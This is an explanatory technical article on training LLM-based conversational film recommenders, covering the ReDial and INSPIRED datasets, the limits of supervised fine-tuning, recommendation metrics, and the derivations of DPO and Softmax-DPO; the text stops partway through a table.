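# Aligning conversational recommender systems built on large language models with evolving user preferences

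## What is a conversational recommender, and what would it mean to align one?

A conversational recommender is a system that learns what a user wants through dialogue and suggests items from a catalogue, such as films, books, products or places. By contrast, a streaming site's home page suggests titles based on past clicks and ratings, before the user has typed anything. In a dialogue, the user can say what they want, reject a suggestion and explain why, and the system can ask questions. Researchers have built such systems for decades. Most new ones use a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). These models make fluent conversation easy, but the suggestions may still not suit the user. Aligning a conversational recommender means getting it to serve what its user wants, which it can only infer from evidence.

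### One request for a film

*Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations* (Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReDial, a collection of about 10,000 film conversations between paired crowdworkers, one acting as "seeker" and the other as "recommender". In one conversation, the seeker asks for something suspenseful but clean enough for the family. When *2001: A Space Odyssey* comes up, the seeker says it might be a great option and asks what else there is. The recommender suggests the older *Planet of the Apes*, and the seeker promises to look into both.

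A program can also play the recommender. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Friedman, Ahuja et al., 2023) describes a fair template, RecLLM, a Google prototype for recommending YouTube videos. Its dialogue manager, the part that decides what to do next, is a language model that receives the whole conversation so far at each turn and writes text. The system sends lines that begin with "Request:" to a search engine and shows the user lines that begin with "Response:". In this conversation, the request might be for suspenseful science fiction, suitable for children, other than *2001*.

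The next step is retrieval. A catalogue can hold hundreds of millions of items, too many to examine one by one, so a fast search picks out perhaps a hundred candidates. The language model can write a query for an existing search engine, or the system can turn the conversation into a vector (a list of numbers) and look up items whose vectors are close to it. The simplest method is for the model to name titles from memory, but it must then have memorised the catalogue, and it needs retraining when new films arrive.

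With only a hundred candidates left, the system can use a slower method to compare them. In RecLLM, a language model takes a summary of each candidate and a summary of the conversation, reasons about the match, and picks a verbal grade such as "excellent fit". The system ranks the candidates by grade, and the reasoning also serves as an explanation for the user. The dialogue manager then writes the reply.

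Current film recommenders keep this outline. In *Retrieval Augmented Conversational Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) assembled a catalogue of 337,731 films. A small retriever picks 25 candidates, and a large model (GPT-5 mini, for instance) ranks films using the conversation. The retriever works only from the films mentioned in the conversation, so the seeker's words "suspenseful" and "family friendly" have no effect until the ranking stage. When a user complains that a recommender ignored a plain request, the fault may lie in the retriever, the ranker or the dialogue manager, and training one will not necessarily fix another.

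Many systems also keep notes about the user from one session to the next. RecLLM stores facts as ordinary sentences, such as a dislike of jazz in the car, and adds the most relevant one to the model's input. de Castro, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation*, make memory across sessions central to their design, arguing that systems that treat each session separately miss how a user's intent develops. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey by Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), treats the recommender as a system that chooses an action at every turn, such as asking a question, retrieving or filtering items, explaining a recommendation, or perhaps reserving a table. On this view, alignment covers each of these choices, so a badly timed question is as much a failure as a bad recommendation.

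### How the language model learns its part

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text.

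The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce example outputs token by token. *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (2023) describes how each reply by the human recommender in ReDial becomes one training example. In one example, the input is the conversation up to the seeker's "anything else", and the output to imitate is the sentence that proposes *Planet of the Apes*.

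Preference training follows SFT and covers any training that uses comparisons, ratings or rewards to make preferred outputs more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later work followed the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. They then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. The contractors preferred the output of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

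Three terms from this recipe recur throughout the field. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible replies. The reward model is a separate model that takes a conversation and a reply and predicts, as a single number, how much a person would like that reply. The reference model is a frozen earlier copy of the policy, usually the one produced by SFT. Training penalises the policy for drifting too far from this copy because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained hard enough to maximise its score will end up producing high-scoring replies that nobody likes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the reference model but replaces the separate reward model with learning directly from pairs of chosen and rejected outputs.

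Lambert lists reinforcement learning as another kind of training, used on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. A program can't check in the same way whether a film suits someone's taste. Yue and colleagues approximate such a check by rewarding their retriever when the final list ranks the film from the recorded dialogue near the top, but this assumes that the recorded film was the right answer.

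A new recommender has no users yet, so it has no conversations to learn from. Developers instead use a user simulator, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user in training or testing. Friedman and colleagues steer theirs either with a short description of the user at the start of the session, such as a twelve-year-old boy who likes painting and video games, or with a new intention at every turn. They also outline how RLHF could follow. Developers would simulate many sessions, pay crowdworkers to rate each reply and each session as a whole, train reward models on the ratings, and then tune the dialogue manager against those models. They report no results from this plan.

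### The preference and the evidence for it

Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they do not claim to have captured human values at large. That may be good enough for a general assistant, since most people agree on what a clear summary looks like. Aligning a recommender is harder because the right answer depends on who is asking. *Planet of the Apes* is a good answer for one family and a bad one for the next, and a contractor who finds the reply helpful cannot tell from it which family asked.

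So the system has to work from evidence about the particular user. This evidence can be explicit, such as a stated wish or a rating, or implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, viewing time or tone from which a preference is inferred. Either kind can differ greatly from the user's actual preference, even when the user is cooperative. Hayati, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *INSPIRED*, collected 1,001 film dialogues in which the seeker accepted or rejected the final suggestion and could then watch the trailer and rate it. Seekers accepted 989 times, but they gave the trailer four or five stars in only 532 of those cases. In 123, they abandoned the trailer or never started it, and explained afterwards that it did not interest them. A system that learned from acceptances alone would count all 123 as successes. The ratings are also limited because they concern only the trailer, and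 nobody recorded whether the seeker enjoyed the film.

ReDial has similar gaps. After each conversation, both workers filled in a form on whether the seeker had seen each film and liked it. Their answers do not always match, which Li and colleagues attribute to carelessness or ambiguity in the dialogue. "Liked" may also mean only that the seeker liked the suggestion. The seeker who promised to look into *Planet of the Apes* may have been sincere or just polite.

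People often come to a recommender to find out what they want, so their preferences may not be fully formed when the conversation starts. Friedman and colleagues argue that the dialogue should aim for a satisfying exploration of the catalogue. The shortest route to an acceptable item is therefore not always the best one, and most turns have no single correct response.

### Three things called "evolving preferences"

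Suppose the seeker hears about *Planet of the Apes* and then asks for something more frightening. Papers on conversational recommendation would call this an evolving preference, but the phrase covers three different events that need different responses.

The seeker may have wanted to be frightened all along, and "suspenseful" was a first attempt to say so. In that case the taste is fixed and the system is learning more about it. Everything the seeker said earlier still counts as evidence, though the system may need to reinterpret it. Preference elicitation is the research area that studies when to ask and what to ask in order to learn as much as possible.

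The user's taste itself may also have changed. Someone who loved science fiction last year may have lost interest in it for reasons unrelated to the recommender. This is preference change in the strict sense, and it makes the old evidence misleading. A good memory can make the problem worse, since a system that stores last year's enthusiasm and never discounts it will keep recommending science fiction.

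The remaining possibility is an induced preference shift, in which the system's behaviour changes what the user wants. A recommender that praises horror films for weeks and shows little else may lead the user to ask for horror.

If θₜ is what the user wants at time t and aₜ is what the system does, the three cases differ in whether and why θₜ changes. When the system is learning about a fixed taste, θₜ stays constant and only the system's estimate of it changes. In preference change, θₜ₊₁ differs from θₜ for reasons outside the system. In an induced shift, θₜ₊₁ depends on aₜ. In the first two cases, the system can only try to fit its recommendations to the user's preferences. In an induced shift, it can also change those preferences to fit its recommendations, so a user's eventual satisfaction doesn't prove that the system served their original preferences.

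A transcript often does not show which of these happened. In the INSPIRED study, researchers gave recommenders tips on sociable tactics, such as encouragement and sharing personal opinions, and found that these tactics were associated with more successful recommendations. When a seeker accepts a film after being encouraged, the encouragement may have helped them recognise a good match, or it may have created the wish to watch it. Some apparent changes in preference are not changes of taste. Friedman and colleagues imagine a user with a seafood allergy who asks for fish recipe videos to pass on to a friend. The system should honour the new request, but the stored fact about the allergy remains true.

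### The standard tests

The standard datasets include ReDial, INSPIRED and OpenDialKG. For OpenDialKG, Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) collected 15,673 dialogues and linked them to a knowledge graph, a large network of facts about people and works. The recommendation dialogues are about films and books, and the chit-chat dialogues are about sports and music. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2023) added Reddit-Movie, which has 634,392 naturally occurring conversations from people looking for a film.

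Kostric and Balog (2026), in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*, explain how a dialogue becomes a set of test cases. Each turn by the human recommender is one case. The system receives the conversation up to that point and returns a ranked list, and the film that the human named at that turn is the target item, the one the test counts as right. Suppose a system returns this invented list for the family-film request:

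| Rank | Film | Target? | Credit if a target stands here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* | no | 1.00 |
| 2 | *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* | no | 0.63 |
| 3 | *Planet of the Apes* (1968) | yes | 0.50 |
| 4 | *Jurassic Park* | no | 0.43 |
| 5 | *The Black Hole* | no | 0.39 |

Recall@k is the share of target items that appear among the first k recommendations. Here Recall@1 is 0 and Recall@5 is 1. When each case has one target, average Recall@k is the share of cases in which the target appears in the first k. Hit rate, or Hit@k, is 1 if at least one target appears in the first k and 0 otherwise, so with a single target it equals Recall@k.

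Neither score changes if the target moves from rank 1 to rank 5 in a list of five, but normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) does. NDCG gives a target at rank r a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1), shown in the last column, and divides the total credit by the highest total that any ordering could achieve. *Planet of the Apes* is at rank 3, so its credit is 1/log₂4 = 0.5. The highest possible total is 1, so NDCG@5 is 0.5.

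If the human had named two films at that turn and the second were missing from the list, Hit@5 would still be 1, but Recall@5 would fall to 0.5. NDCG@5 would fall to 0.5/1.63, or about 0.31, because the best possible total would rise to 1 + 0.63 = 1.63.

Real scores are much lower than these. On ReDial the GPT-5 mini version of the system by Yue and colleagues reached a Recall@10 of 0.124 and an NDCG@10 of 0.072, ahead of every earlier method they tested on both measures except their own Gemini version, which was marginally better on NDCG. A miss in this scoring means that the system failed to name the film a crowdworker once named, and the seeker might have been just as happy with *E.T.*

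## Why is supervised fine-tuning not enough?

A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the ReDial conversation about a family film learns to recommend *Planet of the Apes*, because the crowdworker recommended it, regardless of whether the family would have enjoyed it. Papers on preference training for recommenders usually open with some version of this complaint, but they tend to conflate several complaints, and the evidence for them is uneven.

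### What the loss rewards

Take the simplest case, in which the model outputs nothing but a title. Let x be the conversation so far and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the recorded title. The SFT loss is

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …] = −log P(title | x)

Each term is the log probability of the next correct token, given the conversation and the correct tokens before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole title, so the loss is low exactly when the model gives the recorded title a high probability. The loss is about 1.6 when that probability is 0.2 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9.

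Supervised fine-tuning can make a language model much better at recommendation. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models a user's history and a list of candidates and asked for the next item. An untuned Llama 2 gave a valid answer 34 to 44% of the time and picked the right item less than 5% of the time. Two recommenders fine-tuned on users' histories gave valid answers at least 92% of the time and picked the right item 39 to 53% of the time.

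SFT also prepares a model for other kinds of training. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained a conversational film recommender with reinforcement learning, but first used SFT to teach it the catalogue, the required format (title and year) and how to write a ranked list. If most of the films a model recommends are missing from the catalogue, nearly every score is zero and reinforcement learning gives the model little to learn from.

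### Does SFT ignore negatives?

Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuned recommenders "do not consider negative items", which are items that training treats as less preferred than the chosen one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, likewise say that supervised fine-tuning fails to use negative feedback.

Taken literally, the claim that SFT ignores negatives is false. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the recorded title takes probability away from the rest. Suppose the catalogue holds three films and each title is a single token. The recorded recommendation is *Planet of the Apes*. The seeker has already turned down *Alien* as too frightening, and nobody has mentioned *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, which the family would love. The model gives each film a score and converts the scores into probabilities. One training step,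 with a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, does this:

| Film | In the conversation | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planet of the Apes* | recommended | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.45 |
| *Alien* | turned down | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.27 |
| *Close Encounters* | never mentioned | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.27 |

SFT does lower the probability of *Alien*, but it lowers that of *Close Encounters* just as much. The loss depends only on the probability of *Planet of the Apes*, so a model that gave almost all of the remaining 0.55 to *Alien* would have the same loss as one that gave it to *Close Encounters*. The loss therefore does not distinguish a film the user rejected from one the user never saw.

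SFT can make a wrong title more likely if it shares its first token with the correct one. Training on *Planet of the Apes* raises the probability of starting with "Planet", which also makes *Planet Terror*, a zombie film, more likely unless the probability of "Terror" after "Planet" falls enough to offset the increase.

However, the refusal of *Alien* is part of the input. If human recommenders seldom suggest a film again straight after a refusal, a model that imitates enough of them can learn to avoid this too. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a related point about systems that choose from a list in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. The prompt includes the unchosen items, but the supervision comes mainly from the chosen one, which they argue blurs finer distinctions.

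Hu and colleagues also report a result that appears to conflict with their own claim. Early in the preference training that followed SFT, only 6.3% of the sampled negatives were at least as likely as the recorded item, which they attribute to SFT. However, these negatives were items the user had not chosen, and few users would have refused them outright. The result shows that SFT separates the recorded item from items like these, but it is little evidence of whether SFT separates it from an item the user would refuse, such as *Alien*.

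Developers can also include explicit negative examples in ordinary SFT by changing the task. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes SFT on product searches framed as a yes-or-no question about relevance, with one positive and one negative product for each of 10,000 queries. The limitation therefore comes from training on the recommended title alone, which is the usual way to build these systems.

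### Too many negatives

SFT arguably compares the correct token with too many alternatives. At every token, its loss uses the model's entire vocabulary, which in Llama 3 is 128,000 tokens. *MSL* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that in four Amazon product catalogues, an average of 9 to 71 of those tokens could continue a real title, depending on the catalogue.

The supervised fine-tuning loss can be split into two parts. The first raises the probability of tokens that lead to a real title above that of tokens that lead to none. The second raises the recorded title above other real titles, and only this part concerns what the user prefers. On the two datasets examined, the first part dominated the training signal and slowed progress on the second. The first part also penalises titles that don't exist, even when the user would want them. For example, a fan of the first *Iron Man* film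 would probably enjoy an *Iron Man 4* if it existed.

Their remedy removes the impossible tokens from the comparison and restricts generated titles to the catalogue. They also had to soften the probabilities with a temperature setting, because without it the new loss did worse than the old one on two of the four datasets. With it, NDCG@10 was on average 42% higher than with the better of plain SFT and S-DPO, the preference method Chen and colleagues had proposed to improve on SFT. The new loss achieved this without any information about what users rejected, so some of the shortfall that papers attribute to missing preferences must come from including impossible tokens in the comparison. The data were purchase histories, though, and missing preferences may matter more in conversations, where users say what they dislike.

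*BEAR* (2026) identifies another mismatch unrelated to preferences. SFT raises the probability of a whole title, but recommenders usually generate titles by beam search, which builds them token by token and keeps only the few most probable openings at each step. Suppose *Planet of the Apes* has a probability of 0.3, the highest in the catalogue, while titles that start with "The" share the other 0.7 and none of them exceeds 0.1. A search that keeps only one opening will keep "The" and discard *Planet of the Apes*. Keeping more openings makes this kind of error rarer but does not rule it out.

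Cross-entropy, the general name for this kind of loss, can still be a good choice for ranking. Conventional recommenders often use simpler losses that look at one item or one pair of items at a time. In *Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that when conventional models were trained with cross-entropy or a close approximation, the language-model recommenders of the time looked less effective than their developers had claimed. The loss seems to work better for comparing items in a catalogue than for comparing tokens across everything a language model could write.

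### Copying the recorded recommender

Even with a perfect loss, the model would imitate human recommenders who may have been wrong. In INSPIRED, seekers accepted many films whose trailers they then abandoned, and SFT would treat those suggestions as examples to follow. Some crowdworkers also had no particular wish to satisfy. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* quotes a ReDial worker who, when asked about preferences, was open to "any suggestion".

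The same 2023 study found a case of imitation going wrong. The standard tests included films already under discussion as targets. In one conversation, the recommender mentioned *Terminator* again only to discuss it, and the test counted it as the right recommendation. More than 15% of the targets in INSPIRED were such repeats. A simple program that copied titles from the conversation, most recent first, outscored most of the trained systems. When the researchers counted only new films, the trained systems' correct first choices fell by more than 60% on average.

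The researchers then removed the repeats from both the training and test data, retrained the conversational systems and compared them with language models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The models without fine-tuning performed better on all three datasets (ReDial, INSPIRED and Reddit-Movie), and GPT-4 was generally the strongest.

To find out why, they tested the models on altered conversations. With the film titles removed, GPT-4 had a Recall@1 of 0.032 on ReDial, against 0.015 for a representative trained system. With only the titles left, a simple model of which films tend to go together did better than GPT-4, scoring 0.029 against 0.025 on ReDial and 0.042 against 0.014 on INSPIRED. On Reddit-Movie, where many films appear only a few times, the language models led even with titles alone. Training on the recorded dialogues had taught the smaller systems something about which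 films belong together, but they were much worse than GPT-4 at using what the seeker said.

The study shows that systems trained by imitation will learn a shortcut if the data contain one, and will score higher for it on a test drawn from the same data. It does not show that SFT makes a model worse, because the comparison changes the model as well as the training. UniCRS, the strongest of the trained systems, was built on DialoGPT, a far smaller and older model than GPT-4. It is reasonable to infer that mistaken recommendations do wider damage, but the study did not test this by correcting the mistakes, retraining the same model and measuring the difference.

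### A ceiling set by the teacher

Many developers replace the human recommender with a stronger language model, the teacher, whose outputs a smaller student model learns to imitate. Lin, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Rec-R1*, argue that the student can approach the teacher's performance but never exceed it. Their proof assumes that the student is flexible enough to match the teacher, that training finds the best possible fit, and that data is unlimited. Under those conditions, SFT gives the student the same output distribution as the teacher, and therefore the same performance.

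The conclusion is stronger than the proof. Real students are imperfect copies, and an imperfect copy can err in either direction. The authors' own bound allows for this:

|J(student) − J(teacher)| ≤ R √(½ D)

Here J is a model's average score, R is the highest possible score, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The bound limits the gap between the student's and teacher's average scores but does not determine which is higher.

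The experiment used product search, which is simpler than a conversation. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, rewrote each shopper's query, and BM25, a standard keyword search, ran the new query over 1.37 million products. NDCG@100 scored the results against recorded relevance judgements. For SFT, the model learned to imitate about 5,400 rewrites by GPT-4o. The researchers tried four variants, with or without written-out reasoning and with or without JSON formatting. For reinforcement learning, the model produced 12 rewrites of each query, and training favoured those whose search results scored higher. The scores below are NDCG@100 multiplied by 100.

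| Who writes the query | Video games | Baby products | Office products | Sports and outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untuned | 19.6 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Small model after SFT (range of four variants) | 23.3–26.9 | 19.7–22.8 | 24.3–28.8 | 24.8–26.4 |
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 26.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| Small model after SFT on high-scoring rewrites only | 22.9 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
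| Small model after DPO | 14.5 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 29.3 | 34.6 | 31.9 |

SFT brought the small model close to its teacher, GPT-4o, but it still scored lower in 14 of the 16 comparisons and only slightly higher in the other two. These results suggest that SFT moves a model towards its teacher's level, but they do not show that this level is a hard limit. In the 2023 film study, Vicuna, an open model trained to imitate GPT-3.5, also fell short of its teacher, with about half its Recall@1 on ReDial.

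Reinforcement learning beat GPT-4o by 4.5 to 8 points, but it used information that plain SFT did not. Its reward was calculated from the relevance judgements, using a measure almost identical to the one in the final test. The row for high-scoring rewrites is a fairer comparison because the researchers used the same judgements to choose the training examples. They gathered rewrites from GPT-4o and two Claude models, kept those that scored above 50 on the table's scale, and trained the small model to imitate them, but it did no better than with plain SFT.

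Preference training does not always help either. For DPO, the researchers paired the best and worst rewrites of each query from the same three large models, and the table shows that the result was worse than no tuning at all. Lin, Wang and Qian attribute this to the fixed pairs, which gave the model no feedback on its own rewrites.

### What the model forgets

The same experiment gives the best evidence that SFT can damage abilities the model already had. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the untuned small model scored 58.2, the four SFT variants trained on the shopping queries scored between 30.5 and 35.0, and the reinforcement-learning version scored 60.1. The drop after SFT is serious for a conversational recommender because much of what users type is instructions, such as "nothing over two hours" or "not another sequel".

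The damage was selective. Factual knowledge barely changed, and scores on one programming test rose. In school mathematics, three variants lost between 13 and 28 points, but the fourth, which used structured answers without written-out reasoning, gained almost five. Lin, Wang and Qian suggest that the strict format kept the training from interfering with the model's normal reasoning, though they did not test this. These results show forgetting in one small model, trained on a few thousand examples of a single narrow task. None of the four variants mixed general instructions with the shopping queries, the obvious precaution against forgetting.

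### Later rewards and frozen data

Two further criticisms of SFT rest mostly on argument. The first is that SFT gives a reply no credit for benefits that come later in the conversation. Suppose the recorded recommender asks whether the children mind subtitles, and three turns later this leads to a film the whole family enjoys. In another conversation, the same question annoys the seeker, who leaves. SFT trains the model to reproduce the question equally strongly in both cases, because the loss compares each reply with the record and contains no term for what happened next. This criticism describes the loss correctly, but *Rec-R1* cannot show how much the problem matters in practice, because a product search ends after one step.

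The other complaint is that the training data stop at the moment of collection, while new films keep coming out and tastes change. The closest evidence in these studies comes from conventional recommenders. On Amazon beauty products, Lin, Wang and Qian tested SASRec, a widely used model that predicts the next purchase from earlier ones. It placed the right product in its top ten 3.7% of the time when the products had appeared in training, and 0.2% of the time when they had not. UniSRec, which relies more on transferable text descriptions, fell only from 4.1% to 3.7%. Old data can therefore make a model much worse at recommending new products, but the size of the drop depends a good deal on how the model represents them.

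When a model is fine-tuned to imitate human recommenders, its training data contain only conversations that humans had, and none of the model's own mistakes. Once in use, the model will make poor suggestions that no human made, and it then has to continue from a point its training never covered. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has the same weakness, so the problem is training without fresh feedback, of which SFT is the most common example.

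### Would better examples be enough?

A proponent of SFT could answer that most of these failures come from the data. Developers could replace the recorded recommenders' wrong suggestions with better ones, and if the teacher limits how good the student can be, they could improve the teacher's answers before training the student on them.

Zhu and colleagues do something close to this. They think it impractical for people to write long, well-ranked lists from a large catalogue, because nobody can remember enough of it and personal bias affects their choices. So they start from GPT-4o's lists and correct them in three steps. First, they map each suggestion onto films in the catalogue, by identity or by similarity. Then they ask GPT-4o to grade the leading candidates against the conversation. Finally, they adjust the scores towards the films that people chose in the training data, which counteracts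 GPT-4o's tendency to favour certain popular titles. The student model then imitates lists that GPT-4o would not have written unaided, so training no longer pulls it towards GPT-4o's own level of performance. They still treat the result as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

Supervised data can also reflect later outcomes if examples are selected by how they end. *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) fine-tunes a model on chains of reasoning that ended in a correct prediction, so the early steps are selected by what they led to. A developer could similarly keep only whole conversations that ended well. Regularly collecting new conversations would address stale data, and if the current model took part in them, they would also cover its own mistakes. Adding general instructions to the training data might prevent the forgetting. New examples would not fix the penalty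 on invented titles or the mismatch with beam search, which need a different loss or a different search.

The problem with this defence is that producing better examples requires preference information. To correct a bad suggestion or pick out the conversations that ended well, a developer needs to know what the users thought of them. Choosing examples this way is already a form of preference training, though a crude one, because selection discards most of the information. With a cut-off of 50, a rewrite that scores 51 counts as much as one that scores 99, and one that scores 49 is not used at all. This may partly explain why selection helped so little in *Rec-R1*, while reinforcement learning, which used the scores themselves, helped so much.

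Better examples would not teach the model the family's full ranking of the three films either. Suppose an editor changes the recorded answer to *Close Encounters*, the film the family would love. SFT will then raise the probability of that title and lower the probability of both *Planet of the Apes*, which they would have liked well enough, and *Alien*, which they refused. Nothing in the loss will rank *Planet of the Apes* above *Alien*.

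## How can a user's choices be turned into a training objective?

Suppose the family says it would rather watch *Planet of the Apes* than *Alien*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cannot use that preference directly, because it needs a title for the model to imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived a loss for training a model on such comparisons. It started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and showed that the separate reward model was unnecessary.

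### From comparisons to scores

RLHF needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every film y has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y) in conversation x. The probability that the user prefers film a to film b is then

P(a over b) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

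The model allows for a family occasionally picking the lower-scoring film, but it cannot represent a family that usually prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, because each film has only one score. In ordinary RLHF, developers fit the reward model to recorded comparisons by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

### The best policy for a given reward

Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the frozen copy from SFT. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise

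average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the policy for differing from the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own recommendations. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets how heavily any difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the best policy would recommend the top-scoring film every time.

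This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β × average of log[π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all possible outputs. Call its actual sum Z(x), and call the distribution that results from dividing by it π*. The objective becomes

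β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales them to sum to one. Here is the result for an invented catalogue of three films, with invented rewards:

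| Film | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Close Encounters* | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| *Planet of the Apes* | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| *Alien* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |

With a large β the policy barely moves from the reference model. With a small one it recommends the top film almost every time.

### Removing the reward model

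The formula for π* can also run backwards, from a policy to the reward for which that policy would be best:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over everything the model could write. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards in the same conversation, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. With the table's values and β = 1, log(0.53/0.25) − log(0.39/0.50) comes to 1, which is the gap between the rewards of *Close Encounters* and *Planet of the Apes*.

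Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in place of π* and asked how probable it makes the recorded comparisons. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)])

The quantity β log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward. Training needs only a fixed set of pairs and the probabilities that two models assign to them. The derivation does not require y to be a title, and later work applies the same loss to whole dialogue replies.

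Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong order, so pairs that it already orders correctly have little further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weighting, its summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

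### An older recommender loss

Recommender researchers already had a very similar loss. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) considers shops and video sites that record only what people buy or watch. If an item is missing from someone's record, they may dislike it, or they may buy it next month. The usual approach trained a model to predict 1 for recorded items and 0 for the rest. A model flexible enough to fit those data exactly would give every unrecorded item a score of 0, so it could not rank the items it might recommend.

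Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) works with pairs instead. It takes an item i from the user's record and an item j from outside it, assumes that user u prefers i, and minimises

−log σ(f(u, i) − f(u, j))

together with a penalty on large parameters. Here f(u, i) is the model's score for item i. BPR assumes nothing about the order of two unrecorded items, and those are the pairs it will have to rank later.

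Replacing f with the implicit reward turns the main term of BPR into the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues point out that if the reference model gave every title the same probability, its term would cancel out and the score would be β log π. In practice, the reference model has already learned a lot from SFT, so DPO trains corrections to that knowledge.

However, the evidence behind the preference pairs is weaker in recommendation than in standard RLHF, where a labeller has read both replies. A purchase record seldom shows that the user considered the "rejected" item, and researchers disagree about which items to treat as rejected.

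### Several negatives at once

A recommender usually has one chosen item and many possible negatives. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks a first item with probability proportional to exp r, then picks again from the rest in the same way. With the rewards in the table above, *Close Encounters* comes first with probability 0.67, and *Planet of the Apes* then beats *Alien* with probability 0.73. The whole order therefore has a probability of 0.49.

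Most records contain only the first of these choices. Chen and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of all rankings that begin with the chosen item. Whatever comes first, the possible orders of the remaining items have probabilities that sum to one, so they drop out. What remains is

P(chosen item first) = exp r(x, chosen) / [sum of exp r(x, y) over all the items compared]

Now write ρ(y) for π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), the factor by which a title's probability has changed since SFT. Substituting the implicit reward gives Softmax-DPO, or S-DPO:

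L = −log[ρ(chosen)^β / (ρ(chosen)^β + sum of ρ(negative)^β over the negatives)]

With one negative this is the DPO loss.

For example, with the reference model from the table and β = 1, training might so far have raised the probability of *Close Encounters* from 0.25 to 0.375, lowered that of *Alien* from 0.25 to 0.125, and left that of *Planet of the Apes* at 0.50. The ratios of the current probabilities to the reference probabilities would then be 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The family chose *Close Encounters*, so the other two films are the negatives.

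| Loss | Negatives | Probability of the recorded choice | Push up on *Close Encounters* | Push down on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
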